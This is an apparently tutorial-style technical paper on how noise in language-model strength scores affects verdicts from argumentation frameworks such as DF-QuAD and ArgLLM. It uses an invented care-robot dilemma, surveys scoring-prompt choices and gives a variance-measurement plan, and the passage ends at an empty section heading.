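# Stability of argumentation verdicts under noisy language-model strength scores

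## How a language model's scores become a verdict on a moral question

Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence and logic, represents a dispute as a network of arguments and applies a fixed rule to decide which arguments to accept. In recent years, several research groups have combined it with large language models. The model writes reasons for and against a claim and scores the strength of each, and a formal procedure turns the scores into a yes or a no. This approach is attractive because a person can read the reasons, see how much each one counted and dispute any of them. But the scores come from a language model, which may answer the same question differently the next time.

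### A care robot and a patient's daughter

In an invented example, a care robot looks after an elderly man at home and notices that he skips his medicine. When his daughter asks how he is, the robot must decide whether to tell her. "Tell her" is the root claim, where every chain of arguments ends. The argument "untreated illness endangers him" supports this claim (counts in its favour), while "he asked for confidentiality" attacks it (counts against it). Either argument could have attackers and supporters of its own. For example, "the pills he skips are only vitamins" would attack the argument about danger, and so count indirectly against telling her.

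Suppose the language model inside the robot rates the argument about danger at 0.70 and the argument about confidentiality at 0.60, while the root claim starts at 0.50. These are base scores, numbers from 0 to 1 for an argument's strength before counting its attackers and supporters. A set of arguments with attacks, supports and a base score for each argument is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF ("bipolar" because it has both attacks and supports). To answer the question, we also need a semantics, which is a formal rule that turns a framework of arguments into a result, and a way to get a decision, called the verdict, from that result.

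### Accepting and rejecting whole arguments

The classic semantics don't use scores. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced arguments to points in a network, with attack as the only relation between them, and asked which sets of arguments a rational agent could accept together. Such a set must have no internal conflict, and it must defend its members, which means that if any argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument.

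The grounded extension is the most cautious set of this kind. To build it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that the set so far defends, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. A preferred extension is a conflict-free, self-defending set that is not contained in any larger set of this kind. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension.

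Dung illustrates the difference with the Nixon diamond. One argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that, as a Republican, he was not. Each argument attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion. The grounded extension is empty because it is built up from unattacked arguments, and there are none here.

The robot's problem has the same structure when drawn without supports or scores. "Tell her, because untreated illness endangers him" and "keep quiet, because he asked for confidentiality" attack each other, so grounded semantics gives no answer and preferred semantics gives two. Suppose a third argument is added, "he signed a form that lets the clinic inform his daughter". It attacks the confidentiality argument, and nothing attacks it, so it belongs to the grounded extension. The argument for telling her also belongs,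 because the third argument defends it. These two arguments also form the only preferred extension.

### When an attack fails

Without the form, the deadlock remains. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, see this as the point where logic no longer settles the choice and one needs reasons of another kind. They use the value-based framework, which Bench-Capon introduced in 2002 in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. Every argument promotes some value, an audience ranks the values, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. An attack that succeeds is called a defeat. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, buying a new car would stop Sarah from going on holiday, but Sarah prefers the holiday and makes do with her old car, so the attack on the holiday fails. For Jeremy, a car enthusiast, the same attack succeeds, and he doesn't go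 on holiday.

An audience that ranks the patient's health above his confidentiality will have the robot tell the daughter, and an audience with the opposite ranking will have it keep quiet. Each audience gets a single answer as long as the framework has no cycle of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value. Factual arguments promote truth, which every audience must rank first. Otherwise, an audience that ranked health above truth could disregard the attack "he did take his pills this morning".

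Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect audiences to disagree. They follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that people can rationally differ about what to do in a way that they cannot about the facts. They call an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it and subjectively acceptable if only some do. A verdict can therefore legitimately change when it reflects the values of different people. It is much less clear how to interpret a verdict that changes because a model produced a different ranking on a second run for the same people.

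Some systems let scores do the work of the ranking, so that the stronger of two conflicting arguments defeats the weaker.

### Grading arguments instead

Gradual semantics keep the supports and the scores, and give every argument a final strength, usually from 0 to 1, whereas Dung's semantics place it inside or outside a set. When the network is a tree, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores, and works toward the root claim. Supporters raise an argument's strength and attackers lower it.

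Language-model systems most often use the DF-QuAD rule (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). In the robot's case, the argument about danger outweighs the argument about confidentiality by 0.10, and DF-QuAD raises a root claim that starts at 0.50 by half that difference, to 0.55. If the robot acts on anything above 0.50, the verdict is "tell her". The margin, or the distance from the result to the point where the verdict would change, is 0.05.

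In a second scoring run, the case and the wording of the arguments are unchanged, but the model rates the danger at 0.65 and the request for confidentiality at 0.70. The final strength is 0.475, so the robot keeps quiet.

### The argumentative language model

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents the argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, a system built to decide whether statements are true or false. It is the design that later systems most often extend or are compared with. It works in four steps.

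1. A prompt asks the model for one short argument supporting the claim, and another prompt asks for one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In the deeper variant it then writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments, which makes seven in all, counting the claim.
2. A different prompt shows the model each argument next to the statement it bears on and asks how likely the argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The percentage becomes the base score. The claim itself either gets a score from the model too or starts at a neutral 0.5.
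3. DF-QuAD computes the final strengths.
4. The system labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

One example from Freedman and colleagues is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model's supporting argument scores 0.85 and its attacking argument scores 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75, which is above the 0.5 cut-off, so it is labelled "true". The cut-off is a convention that they chose because it suits a true-or-false task, and they did not tune it.

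Only the last two steps, DF-QuAD and the cut-off, are deterministic, so they always return the same label for the same QBAF. Freedman and colleagues rightly contrast this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer that need not follow from it. But a language model writes and scores the arguments in the QBAF, and Freedman and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which the model picks each next word partly at random. Two runs can therefore produce different QBAFs, and so different verdicts. The "deterministic reasoning" in such a system makes every verdict traceable to particular arguments and scores, which is useful, but it does not make the verdict repeatable.

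The system is meant to be sensitive to its scores. In one of their cases, the ArgLLM wrongly labels a claim false. A user who spots a fallacy in the attacking argument lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, and the label changes to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD such corrections never push the wrong way, so raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's final strength. This is what they mean by contestability. But the arithmetic is the same whether the 0.5 comes from a user's correction or from a chance draw in step 2.

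Later work has mostly replaced parts of this design. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) took the base scores from methods that estimate a model's confidence. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a variant that trains both the model that writes the arguments and the model that scores them, whereas the original ArgLLM needs no training. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive version that still asks the model directly for base scores and lets the user replace DF-QuAD with another semantics.

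Accuracy alone does not justify adopting the design. Freedman and colleagues found it about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested it on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar discussions. The ArgLLM got about 65% right, compared with 74% for asking the model directly. The paper's own method, which builds its arguments around the people who took part in the debate, reached 78%.

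### Where the numbers come from in moral and medical systems

Han and colleagues also reviewed how existing systems obtain their strengths and priorities, and found that they come from a language model's output, a fixed starting value, or explicitly stated priorities. This origin is the first thing to check when judging a system's decisions, because only some of these origins introduce a language model's noise.

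*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) contains the published example most similar to the care robot. A home assistant knows that one member of a couple has secretly smoked a cigarette, and must decide whether to tell the other. The framework follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's reasons carry a weight for the value at stake. The smoker's privacy weighs 3 and the partner's autonomy, which telling would serve, weighs 2, so the argument from privacy defeats the argument from autonomy and the assistant says nothing. These weights are given in the example, but Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in a real deployment designers would set them or the system would infer them from context. If a language model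 inferred them, a privacy weight one point lower would turn the clear answer into a tie.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers only to the facts of a case, not to the ethical principles. In its example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who does not want it, so autonomy conflicts with beneficence, the duty to do the patient good. The risk of physical harm is set at 0.7, an estimate assumed to come from a separate rule-based risk system, and the firmness of the patient's refusal at 0.9. The result slightly favours respecting the refusal, and a human operator can override it. Keeping numbers off the principles removes one place where noise could enter, though a risk estimate above 0.9 would still reverse the recommendation. In *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues), the designer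 writes down explicit priority orderings among values and the circumstances in which each one applies. The example is a garden sprinkler that must balance keeping plants healthy against saving water. Such an ordering can be wrong, but it does not change from one use to the next.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a decision-support system for treating glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines, then writes and scores the arguments for and against each treatment once, in advance. For each patient, the system extracts details such as age and general condition, drops the arguments that do not apply, and computes the strength of those that remain. If a doctor corrects a score, the correction also applies to later patients.

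This makes ArgEval more consistent from one patient to the next than a system that rescores everything each time, but it doesn't remove the noise. The model draws each score once, and the system reuses that score for every later patient. Across sixteen variants of the system, the share of recommendations that agreed with oncologist-reviewed labels ranged from 44% to 88%. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the range is wide because any flaw in the shared frameworks affects all the cases that follow. The variants differed in deliberate settings as well as by chance, so the range doesn't measure score noise, but it does show how much the results depend on a stage that runs only once.

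### Three ways for the verdict to change

The verdict of such a system can change for three reasons that are easy to confuse, even when the facts of the case stay fixed.

The model may write different arguments on different runs. For example, one run produces the objection that the patient asked for confidentiality, and another produces the objection that the daughter would only quarrel with him. Anyone who compares the two records can see that the arguments differ, and the new one may be a good argument that the earlier run missed.

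The verdict can depend on which semantics the designer chooses. Suppose a root claim with a base score of 0.50 has two supporters at 0.50 each and one attacker at 0.80. DF-QuAD gives the root claim 0.475, a no, while quadratic energy, another common gradual semantics, gives it 0.519, a yes. Han and colleagues ran the same stored arguments from their debate questions through a gradual and a grounded procedure, with accuracies of 78.4% and 75.4% respectively. The grounded procedure also passed its result to a language model for the final answer, so the semantics may not account for the whole gap. Systems can therefore disagree because of their semantics, but a designer makes this choice once and can document it.

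Finally, the model may score the same arguments differently. Score noise is variation in base scores that no change in the arguments or the case explains, and it is the main subject from here on. It is the hardest of the three to notice, because the arguments read exactly as before and only their scores have changed. Margins can be thin enough for small changes to matter. In one debate that Han and colleagues examined, the root claim finished at 0.526, a correct yes. When they set the weights of two rebuttals to zero and changed nothing else, it finished at 0.492, a no.

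The scores depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on chance. Before their main experiments, Freedman and colleagues tried three alternative prompts on two sets of 200 claims and found large differences in performance. They sensibly kept the prompts that did best on average, but a team that chose different wording would have built a system with different scores.

Resampling, which means running the same question again with the same or an equivalent prompt or model, exposes all this directly. The flip rate is the share of repeated runs whose verdict differs from a stated reference verdict. If the reference verdict is "tell her" and three runs in ten return "keep quiet", the flip rate is 30%. Rerunning the whole system produces new arguments as well as new scores, so to isolate score noise one has to store the arguments from one run, keep the semantics fixed, and ask the model only to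 score them again.

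## Choosing how to ask the model for strength scores

Rescoring a stored set of arguments requires first deciding what to ask the model. Most systems do this in a single prompt that combines several separate choices. Each choice affects what the scores mean and how much they are likely to vary.

### What "strength" is to mean

An argument's "strength" could mean its truth, relevance, persuasiveness or moral weight. The care robot's argument "he asked for confidentiality" is almost certainly true, since the patient did ask, and it is clearly relevant to whether the robot should tell his daughter. Its persuasiveness depends on the listener, and its moral weight when his health is at risk is what the dispute is about. A model that scored only truth might give 0.95 to both this argument and the one about untreated illness, and the two would cancel out. This is less of a problem for factual claims,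 where true and relevant arguments tend to point to the right answer. In a moral dispute, both sides often start from true premises, so truth scores miss most of the disagreement.

The ArgLLM scoring prompt mixes these meanings. Freedman and colleagues tell the model to act as an analyst of "the validity and relevance of arguments" and ask how confident it is that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement. They tell it to consider how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and whether the argument is accurate and truthful, then to give the likelihood that the argument is "valid". The model must therefore combine validity, relevance and truth into one percentage, with no instruction on how to do so. A true argument that is barely relevant and a relevant one that is probably false could both reasonably get 40%. If the model gives more weight to truth in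 one run and to relevance in the next, the difference looks like score noise, even though either score is defensible.

The prompt also encourages the model to be cautious and give moderate probabilities when unsure. That is reasonable advice for a forecaster, but it pulls the scores toward the middle and closer together, which leaves smaller margins.

One remedy is to ask the model for two separate scores. Han and colleagues had it score the validity of the argument and the validity of the argument's relation to the claim, then used the second score to weight the attack or support. When they merged the two into one joint score, accuracy on their debate questions fell from 78.4% to 76.7%. The gain from separate scores is modest, and they add a second number that can vary, but a reader can see which one changed.

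*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses another meaning of strength. Its judge compares two options attribute by attribute and scores how decisive each difference is. A separate step then adds which option the difference favours. For the care robot, the equivalent would be to ask how much a request for confidentiality should count if the patient made one. This is the closest of these questions to moral weight, but its answers probably also depend the most on the model and the wording, because there is no fact to check them against.

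### How much the wording matters

In a prompt pilot, Freedman and colleagues combined three independently written prompts for producing arguments with three for scoring them, and tried all nine combinations with two open models, Mistral and Mixtral. They used 200 claims from TruthfulClaim, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and 200 from StrategyClaim, whose claims take several steps of reasoning to check.

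The three scoring prompts differed in what they asked for as well as in wording. One, drafted mostly with ChatGPT, asks for a certainty score from 0 to 1 based on clarity, coherence and evidence, but omits the claim that the argument is about. Another follows OPRO, a method that uses a language model to search for better prompts, and asks for a quality score from 0 to 100 based on factuality, relevance and effectiveness. The third is the analyst prompt described above.

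Averaged over models, datasets and depths, accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 63.8% when the root claim started at a fixed 0.5, and from 59.1% to 67.5% when the model scored the root too. Accuracy varied much more within single settings. For example, Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, with a fixed root and one supporter and one attacker per claim, reached 56% with one scoring prompt and 71% with another, both using the ChatGPT-drafted writing prompt. With 200 claims, each figure is uncertain by roughly 7 points either way, so chance could explain part of this gap but probably not all of it. The two scoring prompts must have led to different verdicts on at least 30 of the 200 claims.

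Freedman and colleagues adopted the OPRO prompt for writing and the analyst prompt for scoring. This combination had the best average when the model scored the root, but ranked fourth of nine when the root was fixed at 0.5. A team that copies the published prompts but changes another part of the design should therefore run its own pilot, preferably on its own kind of question.

### Percentages or words

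A percentage can go straight into DF-QuAD and lets the model express small differences, but those differences may mean nothing. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rated each chatbot response ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The ratings changed with the random seed and bunched near the top. On the 10-point scale, responses that people preferred often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. If argument scores bunch in the same way, the verdict will depend on small gaps between high numbers.

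The main alternative is a short list of verbal labels, which the multi-model system MArgE uses. Labels absorb small fluctuations, because an argument that would have scored 0.70 on one run and 0.72 on the next gets the same label both times. But the designer has to assign each label a number, so the score jumps when the label changes. If "moderate" counts as 0.50 and "strong" as 0.75, a single supporter switching between them can shift a root claim at 0.50 by 0.125, more than twice the care robot's original margin.

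Labels also produce ties. When an attacker and a supporter get the same label, a root claim that started at 0.5 stays at 0.5, and the verdict depends on how the system treats that value. The ArgLLM requires a final strength above 0.5 for "true", so a tie comes out false, whereas Han and colleagues accept 0.5 or more, which makes it true. Ties should be fairly rare with percentages but would be very common with only three or four labels, so a designer who uses labels should add a third verdict for undecided cases.

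A short numerical scale is a possible compromise. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares several scales and finds that model scores agree best with human scores on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper studies model judges in general, so its result supports testing a short scale in a pilot more than adopting one outright.

### One argument at a time or two

One can show the model two arguments and ask which is stronger, instead of asking for a number. People tend to find this easier than rating on a scale. It also removes the problem of a drifting scale, since a shift that affects all arguments alike need not change their order. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), model judges gave noticeably different scores depending on the language of a text, but they scored the better of two responses at least as high as the worse one about equally often in every language. In a framework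 with one supporter, one attacker and a root at 0.5, the verdict depends only on which of the two arguments is stronger.

However, forcing a model to choose between two responses can create a difference where there is hardly any. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored the two responses only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 apart on average. When the same models had to choose, they still picked winners, and for many questions with almost no gap the winner changed between repetitions. Superficial features also affect comparisons more than single scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the worse response superficial features that the judge model favoured. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single scores.

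The evidence on accuracy conflicts. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding text is in 47 languages, found that judging two responses together beat scoring them separately by up to 18 points in picking the preferred response. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that single scores were at least as reliable as comparisons on three datasets of political text. Its prompts contained five worked examples, and each score was an average of all the numbers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. This averaging is also attractive for argumentation because it removes the randomness of sampling a single number, but it only works when the model's probabilities are available.

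### From comparisons to base scores

A list of winners is not yet a set of base scores. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every argument a positive strength γ and assumes that

P(argument i beats argument j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with strength 3 should beat an argument with strength 1 three times out of four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable, so a win against a strong argument counts for more than a win against a weak one.

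Only the ratios between the strengths matter: if all of them were ten times larger, the predictions would be the same. The designer therefore has to rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and in all but the simplest frameworks the choice of rescaling can affect the verdict. Small frameworks have a further difficulty. With two arguments and one comparison, the best fit makes the winner infinitely stronger than the loser. Repeating the comparison helps. If the danger argument beats the confidentiality argument in seven runs out of ten, the strengths are in the ratio 7 to 3, and 0.7 and 0.3 are natural base scores. (A person can also supply the order directly, and there are ways to derive base scores from such a preference order.)

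Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested this approach on 1,271 short arguments from online debates about 20 topics. Crowdworkers had already made 13,952 comparisons, judging which of two arguments was better logically, rhetorically or dialectically (that is, more helpful in resolving the disagreement). Twelve open models made the same comparisons, answering "A", "B" or "Tie". Each model ran three times, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the majority labels into scores.

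The best model, Llama-70B with three worked examples in the prompt, gave the same label as the crowdworker in 52.9% of pairs. Random labels would match in 36%, and always giving the crowd's most common label would match in 47%. The model's Bradley–Terry scores correlated with the human ones at between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the measure. Ocampo and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate agreement. This probably overstates the agreement, because random labels get a kappa of 0.286 in the same table, while the standard formula, which corrects for chance, would give them about zero. However, only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

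Scores from Llama-70B had a correlation of about 0.8 with those from Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size from another developer, but close to zero with those from Mistral-22B. Mistral-22B and Olmo2-7B tended to choose whichever argument appeared as "B". They still agreed with some of the crowd labels, because "B" was the right answer about 40% of the time, but this bias made their rankings useless. Showing every pair in both orders would expose the problem. Even Llama-70B gave a different label in about 16% of pairs when its prompt lacked the worked examples.

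Ocampo and colleagues describe the models as stable over the three runs, with label differences in at most 7.75% of cases. That figure counts only pairs that got a different label in each run. In the same configuration, Mistral-22B with worked examples, all three runs agreed on just 35% of pairs. Most of the small models and the best Llama-70B configuration gave each pair the same label in all three runs. This is surprising at a temperature of 1, where random sampling should occasionally change the label in close cases. Reusing the same random seed would also produce identical labels, so the repetition is weak evidence of stability. The small models also agreed less with people, so repeatability alone does not show that a scorer is good.

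### A stated confidence or an inferred one

Asking a model how confident it is assumes that it can report this accurately. Another approach is to have it produce the same argument several times and infer its confidence from how much the versions agree. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues compared direct prompting, which used the analyst prompt, with three such methods, each based on ten samples.

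- Semantic entropy groups the versions by meaning and calculates how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.
- Eccentricity uses a separate classifier to estimate whether each version implies the others, builds a similarity graph from the results, and measures how far the versions lie from its centre.
- LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) uses a similar classifier and averages how strongly the versions imply each other as opposed to contradicting each other.

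In each case, more agreement means a higher base score.

The comparison covered three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini) and three datasets (TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim, which comes from medical exam questions). Each model and dataset was tested with one or two layers of arguments and with a fixed or scored root, giving 36 configurations of 500 claims each. Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 of them, including one tie. LUQ was best in 10, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each. Semantic entropy could not run on GPT-4o mini because it needs the model's internal probabilities. Direct prompting was never significantly worse than the best method. It led the next best method by up to 14.6 points and trailed the best by at most 2.8.

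This result helps designers, because direct prompting also takes the least computation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other methods suffer from the difficulty of comparing long texts. Another plausible reason is that the sampling methods measure whether the model keeps producing the same argument, not whether the argument is good. If all ten versions of the case against telling the daughter mention the patient's request, the argument scores highly even if the request deserves little weight.

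The comparison was not entirely even, though. The sampling methods produce raw values on their own scales, so Zhou and colleagues sorted the values into 20 equal-sized bins and spread the bins evenly between 0 and 1. They think this probably hurt the methods' accuracy. Binning also makes an argument's base score depend on the other arguments in the batch, so a deployed system would have to fix the bins in advance.

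Direct prompting had a smaller lead when Zhou and colleagues evaluated the final strengths themselves rather than only which side of 0.5 they fell on. They used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the final strength and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. Direct prompting was best in 18 of the 36 configurations. With Gemma 2 on MedClaim it scored between 0.297 and 0.353, which is worse than the 0.25 that a system would get by always answering 0.5, so a large margin from such a system is not a sign that the verdict is right.

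Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so their results measure accuracy, not stability. A method could win 25 comparisons and still return different scores when run again. Averaging over ten samples might make the inferred scores steadier than a single stated percentage, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The author or a separate scorer

In the system described in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also gives it its base score. This is simple, and the agent doesn't have to work out what the argument was meant to say. But Zhou and colleagues point out that models can be overconfident and biased when they evaluate their own answers. A bias that raised every score equally would do little harm, but a model that favours one answer may well give its own arguments for that answer higher scores. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*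 mentions a separate decision model as an alternative, so that different models would write and score the arguments.

The best evidence for a separate scorer comes from *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, which keeps the arguments the same and changes only the scores. The verdict can be true, false or uncertain, so guessing is right about 33% of the time. Giving every argument a score of 0.5, which amounts to counting the arguments on each side, was 55.5% accurate on one dataset and 40.5% on the other. Prompting Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the arguments, for scores did little better, at 58.5% and 40.6%. A scorer trained on claims with known answers reached 67.7% and 46.0%.

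The trained scorer outputs a number directly rather than picking words at random, so the same text should get the same score every time. Its scores also varied less across paraphrases of an argument, with a variance of 0.008 compared with 0.013 for prompting (typical deviations of about 0.09 and 0.11).

Training changes what the score means, however. This scorer was worse than the prompted model at ranking arguments by quality, with a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.88. It had learned to give whatever scores lead to the right label, which do not always match what a person would recognise as the argument's strength. Adding quality rankings and paraphrases to the training fixed the ordering, but accuracy on the first dataset fell back to 58.4%. Moral questions pose a more basic difficulty because they have no agreed set of right answers to train on.

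### A fixed or a scored root

The last choice is whether the root claim starts at 0.5, so that the arguments alone decide the verdict, or at a score from the model. Freedman and colleagues use a separate prompt for the root's score because the root has no parent claim to support or attack. This prompt is almost word for word the one they use elsewhere to get a direct answer without any arguments, so a scored root starts at the model's own answer before the arguments are counted.

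One row of results from Zhou and colleagues shows how much this can matter, giving Gemma 2's accuracy on TruthfulClaim with one supporter and one attacker.

| Source of the arguments' scores | Root fixed at 0.5 | Root scored by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 51.6% | 74.6% |
| Eccentricity | 50.4% | 71.4% |
| LUQ | 56.0% | 71.4% |

Half of the claims are true, so random guessing would get 50%. With a fixed root, the scores from eccentricity are almost useless, and direct prompting does far better. With a scored root, the accuracies of all four methods are within about three percentage points of each other. The arguments' scores still come from the same four methods, so the improvement must come from the root. All four use direct prompting for the root, since the sampling methods only work on text the model wrote itself. When Freedman and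 colleagues asked Gemma 2 for its confidence in the same claims without any arguments, it was right 74% of the time. On this row, then, the verdict depends mostly on the root's score when the root is scored, and the arguments add little or nothing to accuracy.

This follows from DF-QuAD's arithmetic. If the root starts at r and the attackers lead the supporters by d, the final strength is r × (1 − d). When r is 0.5, any lead produces a "no". When r is 0.8, a "no" requires a lead of at least 0.375, and when r is 0.9, it requires about 0.44. In the care robot's second scoring run, confidentiality led by 0.05, which was enough to reverse the verdict with a root of 0.5. With a root of 0.8, the final strength would have been 0.76, and the robot would have told the daughter in both runs.

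A confident root score can thus protect the verdict from noise in the arguments' scores. But the root score is noisy too, and its noise affects the final strength more. In the robot's first run, changing either argument's score by 0.10 moves the final strength by 0.05, whereas changing the root's score by 0.10 moves it by 0.09. If the model rated the root at 0.40 instead of 0.50, the final strength would drop from 0.55 to 0.46, and the robot would keep quiet.

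Scoring the root usually improves accuracy. In the main experiments of Freedman and colleagues, it helped in 21 of 22 combinations of model and dataset with one layer of arguments. Han and colleagues found that fixing the root at 0.5 cut accuracy from 78.4% to 74.8%. Accuracy also depended on which model scored the root. It was 78.4% with a decision model, which returns probabilities for a given list of answers, and 75.3% with the general model that scored the arguments. However, the decision model got 77.0% without any arguments. When it was at least 80% confident at the start, adding the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. The arguments helped most when it was close to undecided.

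A model's score for the root comes with no reasons that anyone could read or dispute. That may be acceptable on a factual question if scoring the root adds a few points of accuracy. But on whether to tell the daughter, the root score is the model's unexplained moral opinion, and it can outweigh every argument that a person can inspect. This is a strong reason to fix the root at 0.5 in moral applications, even though the verdict then depends more on small differences between the arguments' scores. A designer who scores the root anyway can also compute each verdict from 0.5 without calling the model again. If the two verdicts differ, the root's score determined the outcome, and the designer should record this.

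## Measuring how much scores vary across runs, prompts and models

After choosing a scoring prompt, a designer still has to find out how far to trust its scores. If the care robot's model gives "untreated illness endangers him" a score of 0.70, the next run might give 0.69 or 0.55, and a single run can't show which is more likely. The designer can find out with a small experiment on stored arguments.

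### A measurement plan

The experiment starts from a reference setting, which fixes the arguments, scoring prompt, model version, temperature and answer format. The designer then changes one thing at a time.

1. Repeat the reference setting at least ten times with nothing changed. The spread of these scores is the run noise.
2. Reword the scoring prompt without changing its meaning, and run each version several times.
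3. Change the order of presentation. If the prompt shows several arguments together, reverse them. If it shows one at a time, swap the argument and the claim, or the two ends of the scale.
4. Send the same prompt to other models, again several times each.

Steps 2 to 4 need repeated runs because scores vary slightly by chance from run to run. If the reference scores range from 0.62 to 0.75, the designer can't tell from a single score of 0.66 whether rewording the prompt had an effect.

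Some providers store the answer to a request and return it when the same request arrives again, which makes a noisy model look steady. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) therefore recommends switching this caching off where the provider allows it. It also recommends at least five runs, and preferably ten. Five identical verdicts are still compatible with a model that gives the opposite verdict up to about 45% of the time.

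The difficulty in step 2 is deciding what counts as the same prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) allows only typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms, and treats a full rewrite as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. That works for a designer who will deploy exactly one prompt. But a test of whether a verdict depends on arbitrary wording should include full rewrites, because another team could easily have chosen one of them.

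Changing one thing at a time also misses interactions, such as a rewording that changes only one model's scores. To detect these, the designer has to run every prompt with every model, at least for a few arguments.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the designer scores the robot's two arguments with two models and two prompt wordings, and runs each combination twice. The numbers are invented.

| Model and prompt | Danger, run 1 | Danger, run 2 | Confidentiality, run 1 | Confidentiality, run 2 |
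|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, prompt 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Model A, prompt 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Model B, prompt 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Model B, prompt 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Because every combination of prompt and model has the same number of runs, the total variance splits exactly into parts. The eight scores for the danger argument average 0.65. Prompt 1 averages 0.70 and prompt 2 averages 0.60, each 0.05 from the overall mean, so the prompt contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. Both models average 0.65, so the model contributes nothing. Within each pair of runs, the scores lie 0.02 from their average, which adds 0.02² = 0.0004. The parts sum to 0.0029, which equals the variance computed directly from the eight scores.

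The next table repeats the calculation for the confidentiality argument and for the gap between the two arguments.

| Source of variance | Danger | Confidentiality | Danger minus confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Model | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Runs | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Total | 0.0029 | 0.0093 | 0.0072 |

(Real data would usually have a further part, for prompts that affect one model more than another. Here it is zero.)

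With the root claim fixed at 0.5, only the last column affects the verdict. The prompt causes most of the variance in the danger scores, but it has no effect on the gap because prompt 2 lowers both arguments' scores by 0.10. Switching from model A to model B raises the confidentiality score by 0.16 and leaves the danger score unchanged. As a result, the robot tells the daughter in all four runs with model A and keeps quiet in all four with model B. A designer who tested only model A would find a flip rate of zero and could conclude that the verdict was stable.

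A shift that affects all arguments' scores equally can't change which of two arguments is stronger, but a shift in one argument's score can. In a larger framework, subtracting the run's average score from each score removes the shared shift and leaves the variation specific to single arguments.

A shift shared by all the scores can still change the verdict. DF-QuAD combines several supporters into one strength before it compares them with the attackers, so two supporters at 0.40 count together as 0.64 and narrowly outweigh a single attacker at 0.62. If a new prompt lowers all three scores by 0.10, the supporters together count as 0.51 and the attacker as 0.52, which flips the verdict. It is safest to compute the verdict for every run as well as the variances.

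In real data, averages over a few runs differ by chance even when two prompts are equivalent, which inflates the prompt's share of the variance. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, correct for this by calculating how much variance chance alone would produce, subtracting it, and replacing any negative result with zero. For scores, the amount to subtract is the run variance divided by the number of runs in each average.

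### Identical requests, different verdicts

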